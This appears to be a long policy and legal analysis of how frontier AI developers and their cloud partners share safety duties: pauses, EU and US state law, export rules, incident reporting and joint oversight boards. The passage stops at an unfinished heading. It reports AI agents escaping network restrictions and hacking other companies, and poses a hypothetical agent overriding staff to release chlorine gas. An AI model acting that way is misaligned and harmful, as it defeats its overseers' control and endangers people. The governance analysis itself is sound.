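### Whether a developer's pause binds its partners

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back work on new models in 2026. No public source settles whether either pause binds a partner that already has a licence.

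#### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays. According to Rojas, a six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, which Anthropic has moved from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, largely treats the delays as one six-week delay to a release. The pause on releases is separate, and Amodei gave no end date for it. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

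The pretraining delay hardly affects partners so far, because the model doesn't exist yet. Rojas also reports that the delay leaves Anthropic's current models available, so cloud companies don't have to remove any.

The effect of the release pause depends on who has the finished weights. If Anthropic hasn't delivered a model to Amazon or Google, they can't release it, whatever their contracts allow. But a partner that wants to launch on the same day as the developer needs the model beforehand to prepare. A partner that already had a copy would be able to launch it, and only the contract would forbid this.

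The word "general" leaves another gap, because a release to approved customers isn't general, so Anthropic could presumably continue to offer restricted models during the pause. If a partner sets the criteria for approval, it could also approve so many customers that the restricted release would in effect be general. A limit on the number of customers would prevent that if only the developer could raise it.

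*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". If a cloud partner offers the model through a service such as Bedrock, the partner must also be willing or required to hold it back.

#### OpenAI's pause on its most capable models

OpenAI's pause went further than delaying releases. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents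 probed US government sites* (2026). The first followed a cyberattack by an OpenAI agent on the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI planned to resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing. But in a letter of 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

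The pause evidently did not cover OpenAI's commercial models, so partners could go on serving the ones they already sold. OpenAI opened its preview on Google Cloud on 21 October, and eight days later the lawmakers still described the pause as in force.

Microsoft's position on unreleased models is less clear. If its rights to OpenAI's internal models survived the April 2026 amendment, it might be entitled to a model that OpenAI had stopped using with tools. OpenAI's announcement described its own decision and did not establish what Microsoft had to do.

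A pause on tool use would also be hard to enforce on a partner's cloud. With many tools, the model only writes a command, and the customer's software runs it on their own computer. The host can reject requests that offer the model a tool, but a customer could ask for the same command as ordinary text and then run it. If the danger comes from the model's use of tools, suspending the whole model is more reliable than blocking tool requests.

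#### Writing a pause into the contract

A contract can remove most of this uncertainty by treating a declared safety pause like a withdrawal on safety grounds and applying the pause to copies the partner already has. To prevent the developer from using safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor, the contract should apply the same restrictions to the developer's own service and require an independent reviewer to confirm the reason for the pause within a fixed time.

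The contract also needs a clause on payments during a safety pause. A developer that has committed to minimum spending with its partner, as Anthropic has, may have to pay for computers while it has no new model to sell on them. The partner also loses sales. If a confirmed safety pause extended the deadline for meeting minimum payments, both companies would have less reason to end the pause early.

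## Working out each party's legal duties

A developer and its cloud partner can divide the work of complying with the law between them, but they usually can't choose which company a regulator will pursue. To find that out, four questions need an answer for each model:

1. Who trained it, and with how much computing power?
2. Who placed it on the market, meaning who first supplied it in the place whose law applies?
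3. Under whose name do customers buy it?
4. Has anyone modified it since, and how heavily?

The answers differ from model to model even within one company, as with Google, which is the developer of Gemini but only a partner for Claude. The EU's AI Act uses all four questions, while the American state laws depend almost entirely on the first.

### Who is the provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, on its "provider". Article 3(3), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page, defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

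Anthropic is clearly the provider of Claude on Bedrock, because it trained the model and customers buy it as Claude. OpenAI is probably the provider of GPT on Azure, because the model keeps OpenAI's name and supplying it to Microsoft for distribution is probably enough to place it on the market. This case is a little less clear, since Microsoft sells GPT as a first-party product and may get it before any other cloud. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines support treating OpenAI as the provider, because under them a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains the provider. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

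A cloud partner that only serves another company's model has no obvious role under the EU AI Act. The Act defines importers and distributors as companies that handle AI systems, and a model on its own is not a system. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and a company that only hosts a model fits none of these well.

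A partner can still become the provider without changing the weights, for example by commissioning a model and selling it under its own brand. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that if a developer has explicitly excluded use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the model's provider. The licence should therefore list the permitted territories for each model. Otherwise, a partner's product team could take on the developer's legal duties by launching a product in the EU.

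### What the provider owes

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

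Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must evaluate their models, reduce the models' risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

Selling through a cloud partner complicates the second duty in the list. Anthropic owes information to every company that builds a product on Claude, but on Bedrock those companies are AWS's customers, and Anthropic may not know who they are. Publishing the documents solves most of this problem. If a document is confidential, the contract should require the partner to pass it on and to forward corrections within days.

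Article 25 sets separate rules for high-risk systems, and people often misapply them to models. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes amendments made in 2026, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Summarising complaints is not a high-risk use, but if the insurer from the earlier examples used the same service to price life insurance, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

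The original provider of that system then has to cooperate, which under the amended article includes providing technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the partner's terms should match the developer's on this point.

Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the model inside it. On Bedrock, the insurer's supplier is AWS, which can't explain how Anthropic trained Claude. AWS can only promise the insurer what Anthropic has promised AWS, so AWS and Anthropic need to agree their contract first. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes more generally that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles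 in the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but the article mentions them only for suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, not models.

The Commission proposed the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, largely to postpone the high-risk duties. Under its proposal, these duties would start to apply to uses such as insurance pricing by December 2027 at the latest, so anyone drafting these clauses should check which duties already apply.

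### When modifying a model makes the partner a provider

The original developer usually remains responsible for a model after another company fine-tunes it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the other company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). For example, it would have to document the new training but not the model's whole history.

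Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for partners that don't know how much computing the developer used. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 operations. If the developer used 10^26, a partner that knows this may use up to about 3.3 × 10^25 operations before it becomes a provider, ten times the fallback. Partners therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, and a developer can supply it in confidence without revealing its methods.

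A partner that weakened a model's refusals with a few hours of fine-tuning would fall below the threshold and so would not become a provider. Only the contract could then require it to test the adapted model.

### The Commission's powers and the planned investigations

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it (Article 93), and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

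These powers are aimed at providers but would also affect their partners. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model, Anthropic would need a contract that obliges AWS to switch it off on Bedrock. The size of the fines also gives partners a reason to avoid becoming providers by accident. The figures reported for Microsoft's income from OpenAI imply that its total revenue is a little over $90 billion a quarter, so its maximum fine would be roughly $11 billion.

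The first cases may come soon. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported the Commission's interest.

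Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported disagreement over whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents were not products that customers had bought, and Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* lists testing and development before a system reaches the market among the Act's exclusions. But under Article 2(8), that exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions.

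If the exclusion is broad, a partner that gets an early copy of an unreleased model can test it on its own premises with few duties under the Act. But even a broad exclusion would be hard to apply to a trial on members of the public, like the one Microsoft ran in India.

### The three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time but gives developers until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors.

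SB 53 (AGORA's copy, 2025) places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software.

By that definition, AWS deploys Claude every time it sells access. But AWS didn't train Claude, so it is not Claude's frontier developer and has no duties for it under SB 53. The same is true under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which use nearly the same definitions.

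The duties are less clear when the partner, like Google, also trains its own frontier models. Google must publish a framework covering "its" frontier models and report incidents that concern "its" models, which most naturally means Gemini. But the clause on transparency reports omits "its" and requires a frontier developer to publish a report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model". Taken literally, that clause would require Google to publish a report on Claude. The legislature probably didn't intend this, since a large developer's report has to summarise risk assessments made under its own framework. A cautious partner can link to the developer's report from its own catalogue page, which takes almost no effort.

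More partners will face this question as more models cross the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of models exceed it today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Fine-tuning rarely brings a partner under these laws. California and New York count the computing power that "the person has used", so a partner that adds a little training to GPT falls far below the threshold. Illinois omits those words and defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using the required computing power. Since a model's total includes its original training, someone could argue that all of it counts toward a fine-tuner's total in Illinois. That reading would classify thousands of small businesses as frontier developers, and a court would probably reject it.

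| What the partner does | EU AI Act | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the model unchanged | Not the model's provider | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| Fine-tunes it lightly | Not the model's provider | Not a frontier developer | Probably not a frontier developer |
| Modifies it with over a third of the original computing | Provider, for the modification | Frontier developer only if it used over 10^26 operations itself | Unclear below 10^26 |
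| Builds it into its own product | Provider of the system, not of the model | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| Trains its own model with over 10^26 operations | Provider, with the systemic-risk duties | Frontier developer of that model | Frontier developer of that model |

#### Clauses that reach the partner indirectly

Giving a model to a partner can count as deployment, because the partner is a third party. A developer that gives Microsoft a finished model to sell may therefore have a transparency report due at that point, weeks before the public launch. The three laws exempt access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and the Illinois law also exempts access for research. The contract should record the purpose of each early copy, so that both companies know when the exemption ends.

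A large developer must also comply with its published framework, which has to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights. If the developer commits in the framework to more security than its partner's data centres provide, the partner's conduct may put the developer in breach. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The RAISE Act preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else, such as its partner, was responsible for a harm, so both companies should keep records of who decided what.

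New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is open and due by 1 January. The drafting is loose enough to worry a cloud partner, because the duty to file falls on large frontier developers but the penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a model without the required filing. AWS operates Claude, so if Anthropic's filing lapsed, New York could try to fine AWS, though AWS would answer that the law did not require it to file. Both states will publish lists of developers that have filed, which partners can check.

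From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit of each large developer. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, but the law gives it no right to enter a cloud partner's premises. A developer that sells mainly through cloud partners needs contracts that give the auditor this right, or the audit may miss the places where most customers use the model.

New York may eventually fill some of these gaps by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the broad rulemaking powers of the state's financial regulator, which will run the scheme.

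### Export rules and customer identification

Federal export law, unlike the state laws, applies directly to the partner. The government has repeatedly changed its approach to AI models, so the dates below matter.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of many closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A developer and partner planning to put a copy of the weights in Melbourne or Frankfurt should still check for newer controls.

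**Selling access to foreign customers.** Export rules traditionally cover goods, software and technology that leave the country. A customer in Shanghai who sends prompts to a model hosted in Singapore receives answers but no weights or chips. This helps explain why nobody has reported that Microsoft's sales to ByteDance broke the law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act and sent it to the Senate. The bill would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology.

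**Renting out chips for training.** According to guidance from May 2025, cloud companies may need a licence if they know that a customer from China or another country under an arms embargo will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The government can also issue an order against a single model at short notice, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A contract should let the partner obey such an order immediately without owing damages. It should also require the partner to tell the developer the same day, unless the order forbids doing so.

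Customer identification is even less settled. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them in January 2025. Two years after the proposal, Commerce had not issued a final rule.

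Even if it did, the rule might not cover the sale of model access. The remaining order covers services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". Renting a server fits that description, but sending prompts to Claude on Bedrock probably doesn't, because AWS has already chosen the software. Developers that want identity checks on their models' customers should write them into the contract rather than wait for the rule.

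### When the partner sees an incident first

The laws on incidents set these deadlines:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The model's provider | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the EU's code of practice, 2 to 15 days |
| California | The frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering it |
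| New York | The frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Illinois | The frontier developer | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |

*In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.*

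The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed it in 2025. It allows 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The laws also differ on which incidents must be reported. Under the state laws, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a model from a partner's servers and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft on those grounds in California, but would have five days to report it under the EU code.

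None of these rules requires the partner to report an incident involving someone else's model, and the state deadlines start only when the developer learns of it. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but under the enacted law the period starts at discovery. On Bedrock, AWS's staff review flagged traffic and Anthropic sees neither prompts nor answers, so days or weeks could pass before any of these deadlines start. A court might treat the partner's knowledge as the developer's, but that is untested. The EU's rule is stricter because Article 55 also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, which is difficult for a developer whose agreement with its partner keeps it from learning of them.

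#### An accident at two swimming pools

Suppose a company with swimming pools in Sacramento and Valencia uses an agent built on a Claude model from Bedrock to control the chemicals in the water. On Monday 1 February 2027, the agent overrides the staff's attempts to stop it and releases chlorine gas at both pools. Several swimmers go to hospital with serious injuries, but nobody dies. AWS's reviewers find the agent's messages at 9 a.m. that day, and AWS tells Anthropic at 9 a.m. on Friday.

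Assume that the model is above every computing threshold and that controlling a pool is not a high-risk use in the EU.

| Who | What it owes | To whom | By when | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Nothing under these AI laws | Nobody | No deadline | It knew four days before Anthropic |
| Anthropic | An urgent warning, if the agent still runs at other pools | A suitable public authority | Saturday 6 February, 9 a.m. | The danger began on Monday |
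| Anthropic | Incident reports | New York and Illinois | Monday 8 February, 9 a.m. | "Loss of control" has no definition |
| Anthropic | Incident report | California | 20 February | As above |
| Anthropic | Serious incident report | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 20 February under the code | Anthropic needs AWS's logs to write it |
| The pool company | Nothing under these AI laws | Nobody | No deadline | It knows most about the injuries |

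*Workplace, chemical and product safety laws may require further reports, including from the pool company.*

The table includes New York and Illinois, although nobody was hurt there, because their laws can still apply. New York's law covers models that operate in the state, wherever an accident happens, and Illinois's reporting duty isn't limited to local accidents either. From 2027, a developer that sells nationwide should therefore plan to report accidents within 72 hours, even if California allows more time.

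Anthropic could argue that no report is due in any of the three states. The injuries fall well short of the laws' catastrophe threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the duty to report depends on whether this was a "loss of control of a frontier model". If a faulty valve controller failed to act on the stop command, the incident may not count as one. But the time limit for reporting starts once the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened, so Anthropic may have to report before engineers have settled the cause. All three laws allow it to correct the report later.

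The four-day delay is the easiest gap to close. The contract should require the partner to tell the developer within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, even if it isn't sure the law covers the incident, and to give the model's version, the time and the known harm. The partner should also keep the relevant records, since Bedrock normally keeps traffic for no more than 30 days and a regulator may ask for it much later. Finally, the confidentiality clause should let the partner go to the authorities itself, including when it believes the developer is withholding a report. All three state laws give members of the public a way to report incidents.

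## Designing joint oversight

Rules on releases, customers and incidents achieve little unless someone checks that both companies follow them. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint review process when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, but Microsoft apparently skipped it.

There are six main proposals for better oversight. A developer and its cloud partner could form a joint board with the power to block releases, apply the same safety conditions to every deployment route, share reports of incidents and misuse, submit to an outside audit, and publish their safety terms. Governments could also require cloud companies to check on the developers they host. Only the proposals for a joint board and an outside audit come from sources that deal directly with a developer tied to its cloud partner. The rest come from broader work on AI supply chains or from industry practice, and need some adapting.

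### A joint board that can block a release

Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board is the obvious template for joint oversight because they built it for a partnership between an AI developer and its cloud partner. Microsoft's description of the board doesn't mention a power to block deployment, so a stronger version would add one. The partner could not offer a model to the public until the board approved it, and the developer could cut off the partner's access to the model if the partner did so anyway.

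A board of this kind combines knowledge that neither company has alone. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see what others in its supply chain are doing. Assessing a model's risks requires knowing how it was developed and how it is used, and often no single company knows both. They were writing about AI services in general, but their description applies to Bing's chatbot, since OpenAI knew the model and Microsoft had the complaints from India.

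The main drawback of joint oversight is delay. A developer that releases a new version every six weeks and waits two weeks for each decision spends a third of every cycle waiting. It can recover some of that time by sending the board a nearly finished version, and the board can give small changes a shorter review.

A more serious objection is that a company could use a veto for commercial gain. Google sells both Gemini and Claude, so if it could block Claude everywhere, it could delay a competitor for a month and cite safety as the reason. Developers may be tempted too. OpenAI apparently earns more from direct customers than from Azure's, which gives it a reason to find fault with Microsoft's safeguards. The contract can reduce both risks by limiting a partner's refusal to its own service, and by requiring the developer to stop its direct sales whenever it objects to the model itself. A company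 has less reason to use a veto against a rival if doing so also stops its own sales.

Microsoft and OpenAI have also tried regular meetings, which are weaker than a board because they keep a partner informed but don't let anyone stop a release. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI planned these meetings with partners and investors, partly to discuss safety and security, when Microsoft gave up its observer's seat among OpenAI's directors.

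#### Whether competition law allows it

A board on which two competitors discuss launches could break competition law, and the subject is unusually sensitive now. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can agree to slow development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from part of the agency's 2025 study, doubts the sincerity of companies that request both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A suit covered in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) accuses the four companies of having already coordinated a slowdown.

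A joint board is easier to defend legally than an industry-wide slowdown because the developer is setting conditions on the sale of its own product. US courts generally judge such conditions between a supplier and a distributor by their effects instead of forbidding them outright. But the two companies also compete, so a court could treat the board differently if its decisions affected the partner's own models. The board that reviews Claude on Google's cloud should therefore never discuss Gemini, Google's own model.

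For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation between AI companies needs special legal protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome official guidance. One warned of "industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The Court rejected that excuse for restricting competition. Good motives therefore won't protect a joint board, so its members have to keep the arrangement narrow.

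Several of the experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. A developer and its partner would do well to request a letter before the board first meets, though one expert's call for "prompt (!)" replies suggests they may have to wait.

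### The same safety conditions on every route

A developer can write the same minimum safeguards for a model into every partner's contract, so that an attacker can't avoid them by switching clouds. This proposal has no single author. The closest working example is human review of Claude Fable 5. AWS says some developers require this kind of review before they let AWS sell their models.

Partners have to pay for the extra monitoring, but protecting customers' privacy is the bigger difficulty, as Anthropic found with Fable 5 on Bedrock. The contract should specify what must be checked but not who does the checking. For example, it could require a search of 30 days of traffic for misuse on every host's platform, and let AWS run the search on Bedrock.

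*Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, points out that each organisation in a model's deployment chain can add its own instructions and can see only the ones it added. Two services could therefore run the same weights and filters and still answer differently because of instructions the developer has never read. A partner should have to show the developer any instructions it adds.

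The developer should also negotiate the minimum with each partner separately. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft met to agree on common terms for selling Claude, three competitors would be setting the conditions of a market, which is much harder to defend.

### Sharing reports of incidents and misuse

When companies pool reports, they can notice a rare fault days sooner than any of them could alone. Some of them already exchange reports through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it covers:

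- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks that get past their safeguards;
- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how;
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Members may use what they learn only for nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving defences and planning for incidents. This restriction makes it safer to tell a rival about a weakness, because the rival has promised not to use the information commercially.

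The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this has made members' models safer but gives no figures. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a commenter on an online forum notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

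The Forum's agreement leaves gaps when used between a developer and the partner that sells its models, because the Forum did not design it for that relationship. Sharing is voluntary. Its nine purposes do not explicitly include suspending a customer, though incident response may come close. Oracle, which sells Gemini, is not a Forum member, although the Forum plans a trial with non-member companies.

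It is also unclear how much the agreement helps with distillation. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that distil their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying a Bloomberg report. The post doesn't mention Microsoft, which holds the Azure records that OpenAI most wants searched. The Forum's director asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export law lets companies share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

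The Forum distinguishes regular sharing from incident reports to an authority and from emergency work to contain an incident. It warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That could easily happen between a developer and its partner. The American state reporting deadlines start running when the developer learns of an incident, so a warning from AWS would start Anthropic's deadline, and Anthropic might prefer not to receive it. Voluntary sharing is too weak here. The contract should require the partner to warn the developer and keep customers' prompts out of the warning.

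### An outside audit of both companies

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI, or Amazon and Anthropic, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports to regulators, because both companies profit from rapid progress in AI. Heim and colleagues recommend additional outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they would consider rules to keep the two companies sufficiently independent, and even limits on the partnerships.

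Their argument suggests a single auditor with access to both companies, though they don't describe an audit in detail. The auditor could compare the developer's list of approved models with the partner's records of the models it ran. This would catch collusion, and also one company bypassing the other, as seems to have happened in India. An auditor who sees only the developer's files, as Illinois's law may allow from 2028, could miss both.

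The two companies would have to pay the auditor and open their confidential systems to someone who also sees a competitor's systems. Auditors have an interest in pleasing whoever hires them, so neither company should be able to dismiss the auditor on its own. The biggest limitation is that an annual audit might find an unapproved trial ten months after it ended, so it is better at discouraging breaches than at stopping them.

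### Publishing the safety terms

Companies could publish the safety terms of their contracts without revealing prices or technology. Cobbe and colleagues make a similar proposal for legal requirements to disclose the arrangements between companies in a supply chain. The information would be useful to researchers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that there is still relatively little empirical documentation of the relationships between the organisations involved.

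The FTC's study shows that it is possible to describe these contracts without revealing commercial secrets. But a customer who wants to know whether Amazon's Bedrock is safe can't learn much from a contract term that might be Microsoft's, so published descriptions need to name the companies to be useful.

Publishing the terms takes little effort, though lawyers may respond by making them vague and moving the substance into a side letter. Even a good published rule doesn't prove that anyone follows it. Microsoft publicly described the Deployment Safety Board in October 2023, less than a year after it had apparently ignored the board in India. The companies should therefore also publish some results, such as how many releases the reviewers delayed.

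### Cloud companies as checkpoints for regulators

Training and running the largest models takes data centres that few companies own, so a government could supervise many developers through a handful of cloud companies. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for them:

1. As securers, they protect models from theft.
2. As record keepers, they log who uses how much computing power.
3. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether the customers' reports are true.
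4. As enforcers, they refuse computing power to developers that break the rules.

Cloud companies already collect much of the data needed for joint oversight, because they use it for billing. From it they can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving one, and how much computing the customer uses. Without looking at the developer's code and data, they can't yet tell which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

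The proposal covers companies that rent out chips, including those with close ties to a developer. It excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, such as Bedrock, though Heim and colleagues note that the same roles could help if a government wanted to regulate those too. If extended to these services, the proposal would let a regulator order AWS to keep a model off Bedrock until the developer had shown its test results. The legal basis is weaker than it was in 2024 because Heim and colleagues built their American example on an executive order on AI that President Trump has since revoked.

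A cloud company would have conflicts of interest when inspecting a developer it partners with. Google, for example, could be too lenient with Anthropic because it owns part of the company, or too strict because it sells its own competing Gemini models. Foreign customers may also distrust a cloud company that reports to the US government, and developers could move to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues propose international standards and spot checks on the cloud companies themselves. These measures would help, but they are still a proposal for governments, so companies drawing up a contract now can't rely on them.

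### The case for separate responsibility

A simpler alternative to joint oversight is for each company to decide what to release on its own service and answer for the consequences. A customer harmed by a model on Azure would then know to blame Microsoft. A joint board can make responsibility less clear, because each company can point to the board's approval. Separate decisions are also quicker, can't end in deadlock, and don't require competitors to meet.

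Microsoft already works partly in this way, reviewing the finished product itself after any joint review. It says its Responsible AI Council, chaired by its president and its chief technology officer, handles difficult decisions. A partner that knows its customers may judge a product better than a board that meets once a month. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) recommends dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under that test, a partner that chose its own filters and customers should be responsible for those choices.

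Separate responsibility works best when one company both knows the model and controls it. Anthropic trains Claude and runs it on the Claude Platform on AWS, so a joint board would add little. Separate responsibility works less well on Azure, Bedrock and Google's own service, where the developer knows the model but the partner controls it. It fails when one company takes the risk and another bears the loss, as with Microsoft's sales to ByteDance.

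A developer and its cloud partner should probably keep their responsibilities separate and make only a few decisions jointly. They need to decide together about new models on a service the partner runs, faults in the weights, and customers that could copy the model. They can leave nearly everything else to whichever company runs the service.

### A worked design

The design below is for a developer whose partner runs the model on its own servers. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

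| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A new model or version; a substantial change to its filters or instructions; any use by people outside the two companies who have not agreed to test it; a customer that trains its own large models and spends over $10 million a year |
| Members | The head of safety from each company, and three outsiders whom both companies choose |
| Evidence | The exact version, test results, known weaknesses, the partner's safeguards, and every complaint from earlier trials |
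| Voting | A release on the partner's service needs both heads of safety and two outsiders, within ten working days; silence is not approval |
| Emergency suspension | The developer or any outsider can suspend the model on the partner's service for 72 hours; two outsiders can extend this or apply it to every route |
| Notice | The board's secretary writes to a named committee of directors at each company within three days of a breach, refusal or suspension |
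| Records | Evidence, votes, reasons and signed exemptions, kept for five years |
| Outside audit | Once a year, at both companies, with a confidential channel for staff |
| Publication | The rules, the members' names, the auditor's summary, and the number of reviews, refusals and suspensions |

The developer alone decides about its direct service, but it has to show the board the same evidence. If it objects to the model itself, it must also withdraw the model from direct customers. If it objects only to the partner's safeguards, the three outsiders can overrule it by a unanimous vote. Nobody can force the partner to release a model. The board can require closer monitoring or an investigation of customers, but it can't forbid a lawful sale.

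A developer with three cloud partners would have a joint board with each one, and the same three outsiders would sit on all three boards. The outsiders could warn the joint board with Google about a flaw that Amazon had found without revealing Amazon's launch plans. They would also hold a lot of power, and it may be hard to find three people who understand the models and have no financial ties to any of the companies.

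A partner that has the weights could deploy a model without the board's approval, so the design also needs two technical controls. The developer's key service can issue separate keys for the partner's internal test machines and its public service, and release the public-service key only after the board approves. The partner's servers can also send the secretary a weekly list of every model version that answered a request from outside the two companies. The list need not include prompts or customer names, so it doesn't reduce customers' privacy.

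#### The India test

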